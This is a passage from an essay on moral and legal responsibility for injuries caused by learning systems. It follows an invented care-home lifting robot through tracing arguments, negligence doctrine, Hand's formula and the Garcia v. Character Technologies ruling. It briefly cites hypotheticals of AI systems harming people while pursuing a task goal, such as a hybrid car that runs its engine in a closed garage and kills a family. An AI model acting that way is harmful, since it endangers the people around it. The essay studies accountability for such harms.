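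The parents Marino and Tamburrini have in mind failed to educate, care for or watch their child properly. These parents had control over how they brought up the child, so we can blame them for a broken window and still hold that responsibility requires control. They had that control earlier, before anyone threw the stone.

### The drunk driver

Philosophers call this move tracing. It bases responsibility for a later harm on an earlier choice that the person made with control and knowledge. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) uses the standard example, in which Dan gets drunk at a party, drives home, and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow. He could truthfully say that by then he couldn't help it. Nobody would accept this as an excuse, because he could have avoided getting drunk, and everyone knows that alcohol impairs driving.

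Matthias says that the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza inspired his notion of control. But their theory includes tracing, so anyone who adopts their notion of control can't conclude that people aren't responsible for a harm merely because they had no control when it happened.

When the robot pulled Tom out of his chair, its makers had no control over it and may not even have known it was switched on. But months earlier they had decided how strong its motors should be, whether to limit their force, how long to test the robot, and when to release it. If those decisions were bad enough, the makers could be responsible because of them, as Dan is because of his drinking. It is hard to say, though, whether the makers knew enough at the time.

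Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argued that this difficulty is much more general. In many of the cases where we want to trace responsibility back, it seems the person couldn't have known what would follow. His best-known example, which Fischer and Tognazzini quote at length, is a middle manager called Jeff. At fifteen, Jeff noticed that the boys who were popular with girls were jerks, and set about becoming one. He succeeded so well that in middle age he lays off a group of long-serving employees in a rude and hurtful way without giving it a thought. He seems blameworthy for this. If his character has left him unable to behave better, we have to trace the blame back to his teenage plan, but no fifteen-year-old could be expected to foresee how he would one day lay people off. Vargas thinks we must give up tracing, rethink what knowledge it requires, or accept that people are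 responsible less often than we suppose, a conclusion that would suit Matthias's argument.

Fischer and Tognazzini reply that it depends on how one describes what happened. They give three descriptions:

- Jeff fires those particular employees, on that day and in that manner.
- Jeff fires some employees somewhere in a despicable way.
- Jeff treats some people badly because of the character he has acquired.

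The young Jeff couldn't have foreseen the layoffs under either of the more detailed descriptions. But he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, and they think this is enough to make him responsible. Similarly, a person who gets drunk can foresee that he might hurt someone without knowing whom.

Another of Vargas's cases is closer to that of the robot's makers. Ruben comes home from a football match after a few beers and tosses his four-year-old niece into the air, as he always does. This time he fails to catch her, and she breaks her leg. Vargas thinks Ruben couldn't have foreseen the combination of beer, excitement and extra wriggling that made him drop her. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that he could have foreseen that he might drop her, since that is the obvious danger in throwing a child into the air. In Tom's case, the gesture and the lawnmower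 correspond to the beer and the wriggling, and pulling too hard is the obvious danger.

Courts have trouble deciding how generally to describe a harm, and the same problem may arise here. If it were enough to foresee that something bad might happen to somebody, parents would be responsible for every harm their adult children caused. Fischer and Tognazzini don't offer a rule for choosing a description, but the one they use for Jeff, "treating people badly", isn't arbitrary, because it describes what was wrong with his plan. The matching description for the robot is that it may hurt the people it lifts, because that risk was the main reason to limit its force and test it thoroughly.

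Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, points out and fills a small remaining gap in the reasoning. If Jeff could foresee only that he would treat somebody badly, how can he be to blame for the way he fired these people in particular? Shabo suggests that Jeff could foresee doing something of that kind, and is to blame for the particular act that turned out to fit the description. Similarly, a drunk driver who gives a woman called Carmen whiplash is to blame for her whiplash, not just for causing an accident of some kind.

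This seems right, and it largely settles the puzzle about Tom. The makers foresaw only the kind of injury, but if they are to blame at all, they are to blame for what happened to his shoulders. It would be odd to tell him that the makers were at fault for somebody getting hurt, but that nobody was at fault for hurting him.

Whether the makers are to blame then depends on whether they were at fault earlier. Miller, in *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance*, defines tracing so that someone is to blame for a later harm only if it resulted from something earlier that he was also to blame for. Dan was to blame for getting drunk without a way of getting home. But a surgeon who operates with great skill, knowing that one patient in a thousand dies of the operation, has done nothing wrong to which a death could be traced. The same goes for robot makers who tested carefully, fitted a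 force limit, warned their customers honestly and had good reason to think that the robot would do far more good than harm. Matthias may well be right that such makers aren't to blame for Tom's injury, but this is because they behaved well and has little to do with their inability to predict the injury.

### What the makers have to have foreseen

Miller separates four things that tracing might require a person to have foreseen. For the makers of Tom's robot, they come out as follows.

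| What tracing might require | Did the makers meet it? |
|---|---|
| They actually foresaw this injury | No |
| They actually foresaw this type of injury | Yes |
| They could reasonably have foreseen this injury | No |
| They could reasonably have foreseen this type of injury | Yes |

Matthias in effect requires foresight of the particular harm for responsibility. Miller thinks Fischer and Tognazzini have shown that this is too demanding. The remaining dispute is therefore whether people must actually have foreseen the type of harm, or only have been able to foresee it.

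Miller argues that if blameless ignorance is an excuse, the fact that someone could have foreseen a harm isn't enough to make him to blame for it. He imagines a Dr Adams, who gives a patient called Jeremy a medicine to which Jeremy is fatally allergic. If Adams couldn't be bothered to look at Jeremy's records, knowing that records often mention allergies, he is to blame. In a second version, Adams does look, and reads that Jeremy is allergic to chemical A. The medicine contains γ, which is another name for A. Adams knows this, and he even asks himself whether the medicine might be harmful, but he doesn't make the connection. He could have foreseen the harm, because he knew all the relevant facts, but he did everything that anyone could reasonably ask, so his ignorance was blameless.

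Fischer and Tognazzini seem to accept the same excuse when they discuss someone who forgets a friend's birthday. They think she is to blame if she never put the date in her calendar, but not if she took every reasonable step and still forgot. Miller leaves philosophers like them with a choice between giving up the excuse and requiring actual foresight of the type of harm.

Requiring actual foresight may seem to reward people for not thinking, since a company could refuse to test its robots and then say that it had foreseen nothing. Miller answers that anyone who avoids finding something out in order to escape blame must already suspect that there is something bad to find, and this counts as foresight of the type. This answer deals better with cynics than with enthusiasts, who don't look for faults because they are sure there aren't any. We could still blame enthusiasts who had earlier realised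 that their enthusiasm might lead them to miss a danger, but many never realise this.

The dispute makes no difference in the case of Tom's shoulders, since the makers foresaw that sort of injury. It matters for harms that nobody listed, such as the gradual weakening of residents' legs. Suppose the makers asked physical therapists about long-term effects, thought hard about the answers, and still missed this one. If Miller is right about ignorance, they aren't to blame, although somebody in their position could have thought of it. If they never asked anybody about long-term effects, they may be to blame for that, much as the forgetful friend is to blame for not using her calendar.

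### When there is no moment of decision

Shabo thinks Jeff was an easy case for Fischer and Tognazzini because Jeff made a decision. Shabo's own example, Greg, never makes such a decision. When Greg moves to a new school, he picks up the sneering manner of its popular children without really noticing. He outgrows the manner but keeps a deep indifference to people he regards as beneath him. Years later, when his bosses ask him which jobs their company should cut, he recommends more cuts than they expected, hoping for a slightly larger bonus. He gives no thought to the effect on the people who will lose their jobs.

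Shabo goes through twelve points in Greg's life and finds none at which he should have foreseen what he would later do. But Greg still seems blameworthy, because he kept ignoring reasons to treat people better, and each time he did so it became harder for him to notice the next one. On Shabo's view, blame can build up over many small choices even when it can't be traced to any single one.

He therefore suggests requiring foresight only where there was a pivotal time. Roughly, this is a moment when someone does something of a recognisably risky kind that may leave him with no reasonable chance to avoid the harm later. Drinking alcohol without a way of getting home is one example. Drinking iced tea that somebody has secretly spiked is another, but the drinker couldn't have known what he was doing, so he isn't to blame for how he drives afterwards.

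If the makers of a robot sell a frozen model that they can't update or recall, its release is a pivotal time because it is their last chance to prevent an injury, and what they could foresee then matters a great deal. If they can change the robots' software remotely, they have more chances for years, and their history may look more like Greg's. They might shorten a test to meet a deadline, let the robots remember a little more about each resident, and put off reading the complaints about rough lifts, without anyone ever deciding to put a dangerous robot into care homes. Shabo's reasoning would still allow us to blame them, as long as they had some idea of where things were heading and did nothing about it.

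Greg is a less clear example than Shabo makes out. Years of sneering at unpopular classmates look a lot like practice in ignoring people of lower status, so Fischer and Tognazzini could say that Greg should have foreseen something of this general sort. Shabo's idea is also harder to apply to a company. Greg ignored all the warnings himself, whereas the people in a company may each have ignored only one, and some will have left before the next came. Blame could plausibly build up in one person over twenty years, but it is much less obvious how it could build up across a dozen employees, none of whom did anything very bad.

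### Delegation and control gaps

Porter traces responsibility back to the earlier decision to delegate. On her account, it lies with the people who chose to give the machine a task that a person would otherwise have done, even though they lost control and knowledge afterwards. One attraction of this account is that it covers the care home's manager as well as the robot's makers. A carer could have answered for how he lifted Tom, but a robot can't, so the manager doesn't hand over any of the responsibility by delegating the job to it.

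Being responsible for a delegation is different from being to blame for it. The manager may have brought in the robots because residents were waiting an hour for someone to help them up. Or she may have wanted to save on wages and not checked the injury figures carefully. She would be responsible in both cases, but Tom's friend would have much more reason to be angry in the second.

*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) denies that there are responsibility gaps. It argues that some harms are nobody's fault, and that where blame is appropriate, it is indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) goes further and argues that the idea of a gap is incoherent. A gap would be a case in which blame is fitting but it is impossible to blame anyone. If blame is fitting,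 there is a reason to blame someone. But there can't be a reason to do something impossible, so no case could meet both conditions.

The argument works if "fitting" means what they take it to mean. It doesn't rule out cases in which blame merely seems appropriate, and they have a plausible explanation of why it so often does. People move too quickly from the thought that something terrible has happened to the thought that someone must be to blame. They also judge the machine as if it were a person. If a carer had wrenched Tom's shoulders like that, we would blame her, so when a robot does it we feel that there is a carer's worth of blame left over. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think it more apt to compare such machines to young children, who also do harm without being to blame for it. (When a toddler hurts someone, of course, most of us do look round for the parents.)

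They are also unconvinced by the worry that companies will use machines to escape blame, because people who set up a machine for that purpose are to blame for setting it up. Miller gives a similar reply about people who avoid finding things out.

In their view, the real problem is a "control gap", in which a machine has less control over its actions than it should and so exposes people to an unacceptable risk. They compare the drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes. Both may hurt somebody, but only the drunk driver takes an unacceptable risk. A robot that is too likely to wrench people's shoulders is like the drunk driver, except that it can't be blamed for its condition. Its designers, its manufacturers and the regulators have a duty to fix the problem, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

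This places the fault in releasing a dangerous machine, which is usually right. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also say that if an accident is blameless, the risk must have been acceptable, and that doesn't follow. The cover that fell into the cyanide bath in *Doughty* was much too dangerous to use, but nobody was to blame, because nobody knew. In the same way, a learning system could be far too risky to use even if its makers had done everything they should to discover the risk. They would have to withdraw it as soon as they learned of the danger, but they needn't be ashamed of having released it.

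Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, is less dismissive of the concept. He argues that it is defective and proposes replacing it with two others, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. The first concerns what people can know about responsibility, and the second concerns who has control. The distinction is useful in Tom's case because investigators might be unable to tell whether his injury came from the original design, a later update or something the staff did. Somebody could then be fully to blame without anyone being able to work out who. To Tom this would feel exactly like a responsibility gap, but better records might close it.

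### Answering for a harm without being at fault

Even if the makers were careful, they may still owe Tom an answer. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people can be morally answerable for harm without being to blame for it, which he calls strict moral answerability. On his view, people are answerable if they caused the harm and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they did everything the obligation required.

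Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would be appalled if he shrugged and said that it had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the child's parents an acknowledgement and an account of what happened, though the account may simply be that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control. In support, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today but can't, it persists as a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver had a reason to keep pedestrians safe, and now that he can't do that for this child, the next best thing includes answering to her parents.

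The makers of a lifting robot have an obligation to guard against hurting the people it lifts. Their robot hurt Tom, so they owe him an answer, however careful they were and whether or not they could have foreseen the particular accident. It doesn't matter much that they can't explain what happened among the robot's parameters. Kiener distinguishes answering for a harm from giving a sophisticated report of how it came about.

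Kiener argues that such cases contain an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. He imagines a self-driving car whose software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. The owner has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither the software error nor the tyres would have caused harm alone, but together they cause a crash. In Kiener's view, the programmer and the owner are each answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others are responsible too. Testers, regulators and the designers of the car's displays may also be answerable.

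The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks that the lorry driver isn't answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect anything about his judgement. Kiener admits that his own argument isn't conclusive. You could accept that the driver should speak to the parents but see this as a matter of decency, which requires no new kind of responsibility. In a book built around the lorry driver, Kiener (2025) defends strict answerability as the best way out of a paradox in which three claims about the case are each plausible but can't all be true.

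The makers seem to owe Tom something that a blameless stranger wouldn't, whatever we call it. But when everyone from the regulator to the person who bought the tyres owes him an answer, many of them may answer politely without feeling much concern.

The makers also can't give quite the same answer as the lorry driver. He had no reason to expect his one accident, while the makers of a thousand robots expected about 36 injuries a year, on the invented figures used earlier. They can truthfully tell Tom that they did their best and that what happened in his room was beyond their control. But he could ask why they went ahead knowing that about 36 people a year would be in his position, and they would owe him an answer to that as well.

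### Blame for the risk and blame for the injury

Suppose two companies release equally dangerous robots after skipping the same tests. One company's robot injures Tom. The other company sold only a few robots, and by chance they never hurt anybody. Both companies took the same sort of risk with the same carelessness, so they seem to deserve the same blame. But most people would be much angrier with the company that injured Tom. Philosophers call this moral luck, because what we blame people for seems to depend partly on things they couldn't control.

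Shabo describes one way of getting rid of it, which he credits to Khoury. On this view, we are never to blame for the consequences of our actions, which matter only as evidence of how much we cared about other people when we acted. The two companies would then be equally to blame, and Tom's injury would just have drawn attention to one of them. Shabo objects that this doesn't cover everything we blame people for. A drunk man's decision to drive is a result of his drinking, but it is also a decision, so it isn't a mere consequence in Khoury's sense.

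A less drastic view is that the two companies are equally to blame for taking the risk, but only one is also to blame for an injury. That company has more to apologise for, though it behaved no worse. This fits how people talk about drunk drivers. We can think that a driver who got home safely was just as reckless as one who killed somebody, and still hold only the second responsible for a death.

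Luck matters much less when there are many robots. If the manager of a care home was careless in choosing its only robot, it is mostly a matter of luck whether she will have an injury to blame herself for. The maker of a thousand such robots is practically certain to injure somebody within the year, so when it decides to take the risk, it is in effect deciding that some people will get hurt, and only who they are is left to chance. A maker that released the robots carelessly could tell Tom that he was unlucky, but it could hardly claim that it was unlucky that someone got hurt.

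Even so, showing that a maker is to blame for a risk doesn't always show that it is to blame for a particular injury. Suppose the maker skipped training that would have cut injuries from 36 a year to 12. Its carelessness then causes about 24 injuries a year. If it had instead left out a force limit, investigators could check whether a limit would have stopped the robot from pulling Tom so hard. With the missing training, there may be no way to tell, because nobody knows what the better-trained robot would have done when it met the gesture and the lawnmower. If nothing else distinguishes Tom from the other 35 people injured that year, there is about a two in three chance that the training would have spared him. His friend can be sure that the maker wrongly put Tom at risk, and almost sure that it injured about 24 people who would otherwise have been fine, but may never know whether Tom was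 one of them.

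## Negligence: duty and reasonable care under known unpredictability

Suppose Tom's care home is in the United States and he sues the robot's maker for negligence. A court has to decide whether the maker owed him a duty of care and whether it breached that duty. In most states, both decisions depend partly on what the maker could have foreseen. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that courts look for different things at the two stages.

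### Duty, and who decides it

Whether the maker owed a duty is a question of law for the judge, while a jury usually decides breach and proximate cause. If the judge finds no duty, the case ends before a jury considers how the maker behaved.

Tom has no contract with the maker, and in the nineteenth century that would probably have defeated his claim. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that a car manufacturer could owe a duty to anyone its carelessness might foreseeably injure, not only to its direct buyers. Judge Cardozo wrote that opinion, and later used foreseeability to narrow the duty of care in *Palsgraf*, the case of the fireworks on the railway platform. He held that the railway owed Mrs Palsgraf no duty because she stood outside the zone of foreseeable danger. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty of care to people in general and that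 foreseeability belongs under proximate cause, where a jury can consider it.

American courts still disagree about what has to be foreseeable when they decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care. The law professor Jonathan Cardi reviewed the case law of every US jurisdiction for a study published in 2011. He found that nearly all courts considered foreseeability, and often called it the most important factor. They split roughly equally between focusing on the harm, on harm to the particular plaintiff, on the risk, and on foreseeability in general. Abungu reports that little has changed since.

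They also differed in how much detail they considered. Most examined the plaintiff's particular injury or risk. Others said they were asking whether the defendant had created a general class of risk, but often studied the details of the case to see whether the plaintiff fitted the class. Only a handful kept consistently to the general question and left the particular injury for later.

Tom would do well in that last sort of court, since a lifting robot obviously creates a risk of injuring the people it lifts. In a court that looks at particulars, the maker's lawyers would bring up the gesture and the lawnmower. Tom could answer that the general kind of harm is enough, as it usually is for proximate cause, but he would have to persuade a judge before the case could reach a jury.

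Arizona and Wisconsin have avoided the problem by removing foreseeability from the duty stage, as the Restatement (Third) recommends. Their courts thought judges often misused it there, and that juries should decide it because it depends so heavily on the facts.

### What reasonable care costs

At the breach stage, jurors consider how likely the defendant's conduct was to hurt someone, how bad the injuries might be, and what precautions were available. They don't need to find that the defendant could have foreseen the exact injury. Cardi gives the example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. The drivers will owe very different amounts in damages, but they were equally negligent because both exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

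Judge Learned Hand turned these factors into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Let B be the burden of taking a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

In other words, care is lacking when a precaution costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

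On the invented figures used earlier, a lifting robot does 7,300 lifts a year and injures someone once in every 200,000 lifts, or 0.0365 times a year. If the average injury does €40,000 worth of harm, each robot causes €1,460 of expected harm a year. Suppose a force limiter would cost €300 a year and halve the risk. It would prevent €730 of expected harm a year, more than it costs, so a maker that leaves it out is careless. Leaving it out of a thousand robots would save the maker €300,000 a year and result in about 18 injuries a year that the limiter would have prevented.

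The cost of a precaution should be compared with the harm it prevents, not with all the harm the robot does. A €1,000 limiter would cost less than the €1,460 total harm, but it would prevent only €730 of it. One precaution can also make another less valuable. Once the robot has the €300 limiter, a €500 sensor that halves the remaining risk prevents only €365 of harm, so the maker may leave it out.

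The calculation needs only a rate, an average severity and an estimate of how much the precaution would help, and a maker can often get all three from testing. Negligence law has long relied on this kind of knowledge. A driver who speeds past a school can be negligent without knowing which child might run into the road, or whether any will.

Failing to measure its injury rate doesn't excuse a maker from this calculation, either. After 10,000 lifts without an injury, the true rate could still be 1 in 3,300, and at that rate the €300 limiter would save about €44,000 a year.

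The formula is less useful when nobody can estimate P, as with torn stitches in a hospital where the robot has never worked. It also requires some idea of what a precaution would achieve. Engineers can fairly easily predict what a force limiter will do, but another month of training might halve the robot's errors or just replace them with different ones.

Some legal scholars also think that the formula undervalues people's bodies. Gregory Keating, whom Abungu cites, argues that the law should prevent physical harm as far as is reasonably possible instead of weighing it against costs as the formula does. The €1,000 limiter would cost about €55,000 for each €40,000 injury it prevented, so under Hand's formula the maker needn't fit it. Keating might well say that the maker should, because it would lose only money, while a resident might lose the use of an arm. Applying either approach requires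 knowing the injury rate, but not how the next injury will happen.

### If the builders can't foresee it, who can?

Several scholars have argued that learning systems make negligence law unworkable. Yavar Bathaee argued in 2018 that AI models find patterns humans can't picture and solutions they wouldn't think of. He asked how the law can expect a reasonable person to foresee what a system will do if the people who built it can't. Abungu finds similar reasoning in the work of Ryan Calo, Weston Kowert and others.

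Calo's best-known example, from 2015, is a hybrid car that learns it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery. One night it runs its petrol engine in a closed garage to charge the battery, and the fumes kill the family in the house. Hardly anybody would have predicted that chain of events, but every car engineer knows that exhaust fumes in a closed garage can kill. The makers could have prevented the car from running its engine there unattended without working out what might lead it to do so.

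At the breach stage, negligence doesn't require people to foresee particular outputs, and the makers of a learning system can often foresee the kinds of harm it may do much better than an ordinary person could. Bathaee's argument therefore has less force at that stage. It has more force in states whose judges look closely at the particular injury when deciding duty. It also has force where the kind of harm is new, since no formula can require a maker to guard against something that no careful person would have thought of.

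Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland make the related argument that, since nobody can forecast all the ways an AI system might cause harm, nobody can know which tests or safety measures would be enough to prevent it. This is true if "enough" means enough to prevent every injury, but reasonable care doesn't require that. A maker may know how to halve injuries even if it can't eliminate them. Benhamou and Ferland are more convincing about evidence. If Tom can't reconstruct what the robot did, he may be unable to show which of the maker's lapses hurt him, or whether any did.

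People who use learning systems are in a harder position than people who make them. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), the law professor Andrew Selbst argued that AI puts a layer of code between a person's decision and its consequences. The user can't read this code, and it relies on statistics that are often counterintuitive, so she can't predict its errors or allow for them.

A doctor who uses software to find tumours in scans may know as well as its makers do that it is wrong once in a hundred times. But if the software is useful because it notices things she can't see, she has no good way to tell which of its answers are wrong. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, she may make more mistakes than she prevents. She could check every scan from scratch, but then she would gain little from having the software.

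The manager of Tom's care home had a similar problem. She couldn't adjust the robot's training or see what it had learned, and once it began to pull, the carer in the room could do little. Her precautions were mostly decisions about the robot as a whole: whether to buy it, which residents it should lift, and whether to turn it off after a complaint. A court could find her careless in any of these decisions, but could hardly blame her for failing to foresee what the robot would do while the lawnmower was running. The makers had many more precautions available, which is a good reason to expect more of them.

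### Opacity as a choice

Abungu thinks that scholars like Bathaee have too readily accepted unpredictability as a fact of nature. He argues that developers choose it. His argument builds on a 2024 article by Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar about abstraction, the engineering practice of describing a component by its inputs, outputs and the relation between them. An engineer may describe a coffee machine as something that turns water and beans into coffee, which leaves out where the water and beans come from. Whoever decides what to leave out also makes a claim, usually without saying so, about what other people are responsible for.

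In Abungu's account, the developers of an AI agent make a choice of this kind when they specify a goal and let a learning procedure find whatever rules achieve it. They could have used decision trees, written rules or small neural networks, which are easier to understand, but they preferred accuracy and scale. They also chose to let the agent act without human approval. Abungu concludes that they shouldn't be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defence, because they "engineered" it.

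He considers three counterarguments:

- **Unpredictability comes from the nature of these systems, not from abstraction.** Critics could point to emergent behaviour and the limits of what designers can know. Abungu replies that deep learning just carries abstraction into very complex territory, and that more thoughtful choices could make systems significantly less opaque and less unpredictable.
- **AI companies spend heavily on interpretability**, the study of what goes on inside a model, so they can't have ignored the problem. He replies that this work mostly reacts to a difficulty the companies created, and that they still put performance first.
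- **Everyone in the industry builds systems this way**, so it must be reasonable. He replies that courts don't let an industry set its own standard of care.

Abungu's reply about industry custom is the best of the three. Hand himself held in 1932 that tug owners were at fault for going to sea without working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time. The reply about interpretability is weaker. Developers spend heavily on research into understanding their models, which suggests that they want transparency and haven't achieved it, so opacity looks less like a choice. Abungu's answer about the nature of these systems depends on what the alternatives can do.

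### When no predictable system could do the job

Suppose first that the makers of the lifting robot could have built it with written rules, and that it would have been just as useful and no more dangerous. Its engineers could then have found its faults by reading the rules and corrected them before anyone got hurt. Choosing a neural network because it was quicker to build would look careless, and Abungu's argument would apply well. Abungu cites Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who urges people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

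Now suppose the rule-based robot can't adapt to different bodies and hurts people twice as often. A thousand of them would cause about 73 injuries a year instead of 36. The makers would understand these injuries much better, but the residents would be worse off. In a machine that lifts people, reads scans or drives a car, accuracy is a large part of safety, so a developer who gives up some predictability for more accuracy may be taking more care. Abungu tends instead to treat accuracy as something developers pursue for commercial reasons, at the public's expense.

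For some jobs, no predictable system is good enough. Nobody has written rules that recognise faces as well as a neural network does, and a decision tree can't do the open-ended office work that people give to AI agents. Abungu comes close to admitting this when he writes that "the risks created by abstraction are inseparable from the benefits". If so, the developers of an agent could not have built the same agent without the opacity, and could only choose whether to build and release it.

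That is still a choice, but it doesn't support Abungu's conclusion. His argument resembles the tracing argument about the drunk driver, but drinking before driving was already wrong, whereas choosing a neural network to read scans usually isn't. Choosing one gives the developers a duty to be careful, just as deciding to operate gives a surgeon that duty, but it doesn't show that they were careless.

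The argument is stronger for autonomy than for opacity. Even if developers can't make an agent's reasoning readable, they can usually decide what it may do without permission. They can require a customer-service agent to get a person's approval for large refunds, or give a lifting robot a motor too weak to wrench a shoulder. These are ordinary precautions with costs that a jury can weigh, and a developer can't claim that the technology forced it to omit them.

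### A duty that covers a whole category

Abungu's proposal is more modest than his argument about choice. It covers cases where an agent working with little or no human oversight causes a personal injury and the victim sues the developer. He proposes that courts keep existing rules wherever these already treat victims fairly, decide duty by broad categories instead of the details of each case, and leave those details to the jury at the stages of breach and proximate cause.

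The changes he wants therefore depend on how a state's courts now decide duty.

| How courts treat foreseeability at the duty stage | Examples | What Abungu would change |
|---|---|---|
| They in effect presume it in every case | Oregon | Nothing |
| They presume a duty, but public policy can defeat it | Iowa, Nebraska | Allow this only in extraordinary cases, such as a threat to national security |
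| They examine the facts of each case | New York | Treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable |

Abungu's main example is an agent that schedules operations for a hospital and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, after which the patient dies. Where courts examine the facts at the duty stage, the developer could argue that no reasonable developer could have anticipated the error, because it came from an odd interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. The judge might agree and end the case there. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would ask only whether the agent had malfunctioned, or something similar, and whether somebody was hurt. The family would then still have to convince a jury that the developer had been careless and that the carelessness caused the death.

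This seems right even without the argument about choice. The developer of an agent that schedules heart operations knows that mistakes can kill patients, which is reason enough for the developer to owe them a duty of care. Maarten Herbosch, another legal scholar, similarly argues, without relying on choice, that it should be enough that a reasonable developer could foresee the category of harm. Gabriel Weil wants courts to take a comparably broad view of foreseeability, though when they consider proximate cause.

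Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to taking foreseeability out of duty. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harms won't make people take more care, because people can't guard against what they can't foresee. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at later stages of the analysis, and that his rule might encourage developers to build more transparent systems. He could have added that people often guard against a general kind of event without foreseeing the particular one, as robot makers do when they fit a force limiter.

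Abungu's category may also be too broad. Misuse, misalignment and malfunction cover nearly every way an agent could injure someone, so developers would nearly always owe a duty and many more cases would reach a jury. Abungu answers that his rule applies to a small share of AI systems. That share may not stay small, since his own examples of agents that manage multi-step tasks include products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. But drivers also owe a duty to nearly everyone they might hit, and this doesn't make them liable for every crash. The jury separates careful drivers from careless ones mainly by deciding whether they breached that duty. Abungu's rule would likewise help Tom only with the first step of his claim, which is to establish a duty.

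### Reasons for failure and conditions of use

*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, puts more weight than Abungu does on what went wrong inside the system. It argues that there is a "foreseeability gap" because AI makes unusual and even unforeseeable errors, while the categories of tort law incorporate foreseeability. It proposes basing liability on why the system failed. Developers would therefore have to track provenance, meaning where the parts of their workflow came from.

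Records could be very useful to Tom if they showed that his robot had never trained on noisy rooms, that an update had removed a safety check, or that the care home had switched something off. Each would point to a different lapse, and perhaps a different defendant. Good records would also help him prove factual cause. If a precaution would have halved the risk, there is only an even chance that it would have spared him. Without other evidence, that falls just short of the usual standard of more likely than not.

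But records of where a system came from don't always show why it did something. If the cause lies somewhere in the robot's parameters, there may be no reason that anyone can state in words, and a rule based on reasons then needs a default. One possible default comes from American courts, which Abungu notes have sometimes made defendants disprove causation when the defendants' own conduct left the victim without evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), for example, a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, so nobody could say how it had happened. The California Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the hotel. A court could do the same to a developer that had carelessly failed to keep records. Doing so would be harsher on a developer that had kept good records of a system nobody can explain.

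System safety, a branch of engineering, relies much less on finding the reason for an error. Engineers start with the losses they want to prevent and work back to hazards, which are conditions that could lead to such a loss in the wrong circumstances. Then they look for ways to keep the system out of those conditions. For a lifting robot, one hazard is that the arm pulls harder than the resident's joints can stand, whether because the robot misread a gesture, learned a bad habit or received a faulty update.

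The engineer Nancy Leveson, who developed much of this approach, investigated one example with Clark Turner. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had one of the same software errors, but its hardware blocked the beam when the settings were wrong, so the error did little more than blow fuses. The manufacturer left this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Neither machine could learn, but the lesson also applies to learning systems, because the Therac-20's hardware protected patients from an error that nobody had found.

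Leveson's method also covers how people use a machine. An engineer would ask what happens if the robot pulls when it shouldn't, fails to hold when it should, starts too early or stops too late in real rooms with noise, distracted carers and residents who can't let go. This might lead to a force limit, a release that the resident can reach, and a rule that the robot stops if it doesn't recognise a signal. Tom's lawyer could ask in front of a jury why the maker had left out each of these safeguards.

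This works best for machines whose harmful actions are easy to describe in physical terms. Limits are much harder to draw up for a system that talks, because no sensor detects dangerous advice as reliably as one detects too much force, and the same sentence may be harmless to one user and disastrous for another. But a company can still set the conditions of use, including who may use a chatbot, for how long and for what, without predicting anything it will say. Several of these decisions came up in the best-known American case so far.

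### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to it and withdrew from the rest of his life, and in February 2024 he died by suicide shortly after exchanging messages with one of the characters. She sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that they had owed her son no duty of care.

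In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected one argument for a duty and accepted another. A defendant doesn't ordinarily have a duty to prevent somebody's suicide, but can acquire one by taking custody of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that the companies had no physical custody of her son, but argued that their control over the app was enough. The judge found no legal authority for this.

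However, Florida also recognises a duty whenever an activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and the defendant can control that risk. The judge found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet this test. She alleged, for example, that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by the same founders in 2021, citing its policies on safety and fairness, and that Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The judge held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control by releasing the app to the public.

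She didn't ask whether anybody could have predicted the messages, or what they would mean to this boy, because Florida's general test didn't require it. The test is close to what Abungu wants for states like New York. It also supports his conclusion without relying on his argument about choice, because the duty came from releasing something with known risks, whether or not a more predictable chatbot was possible.

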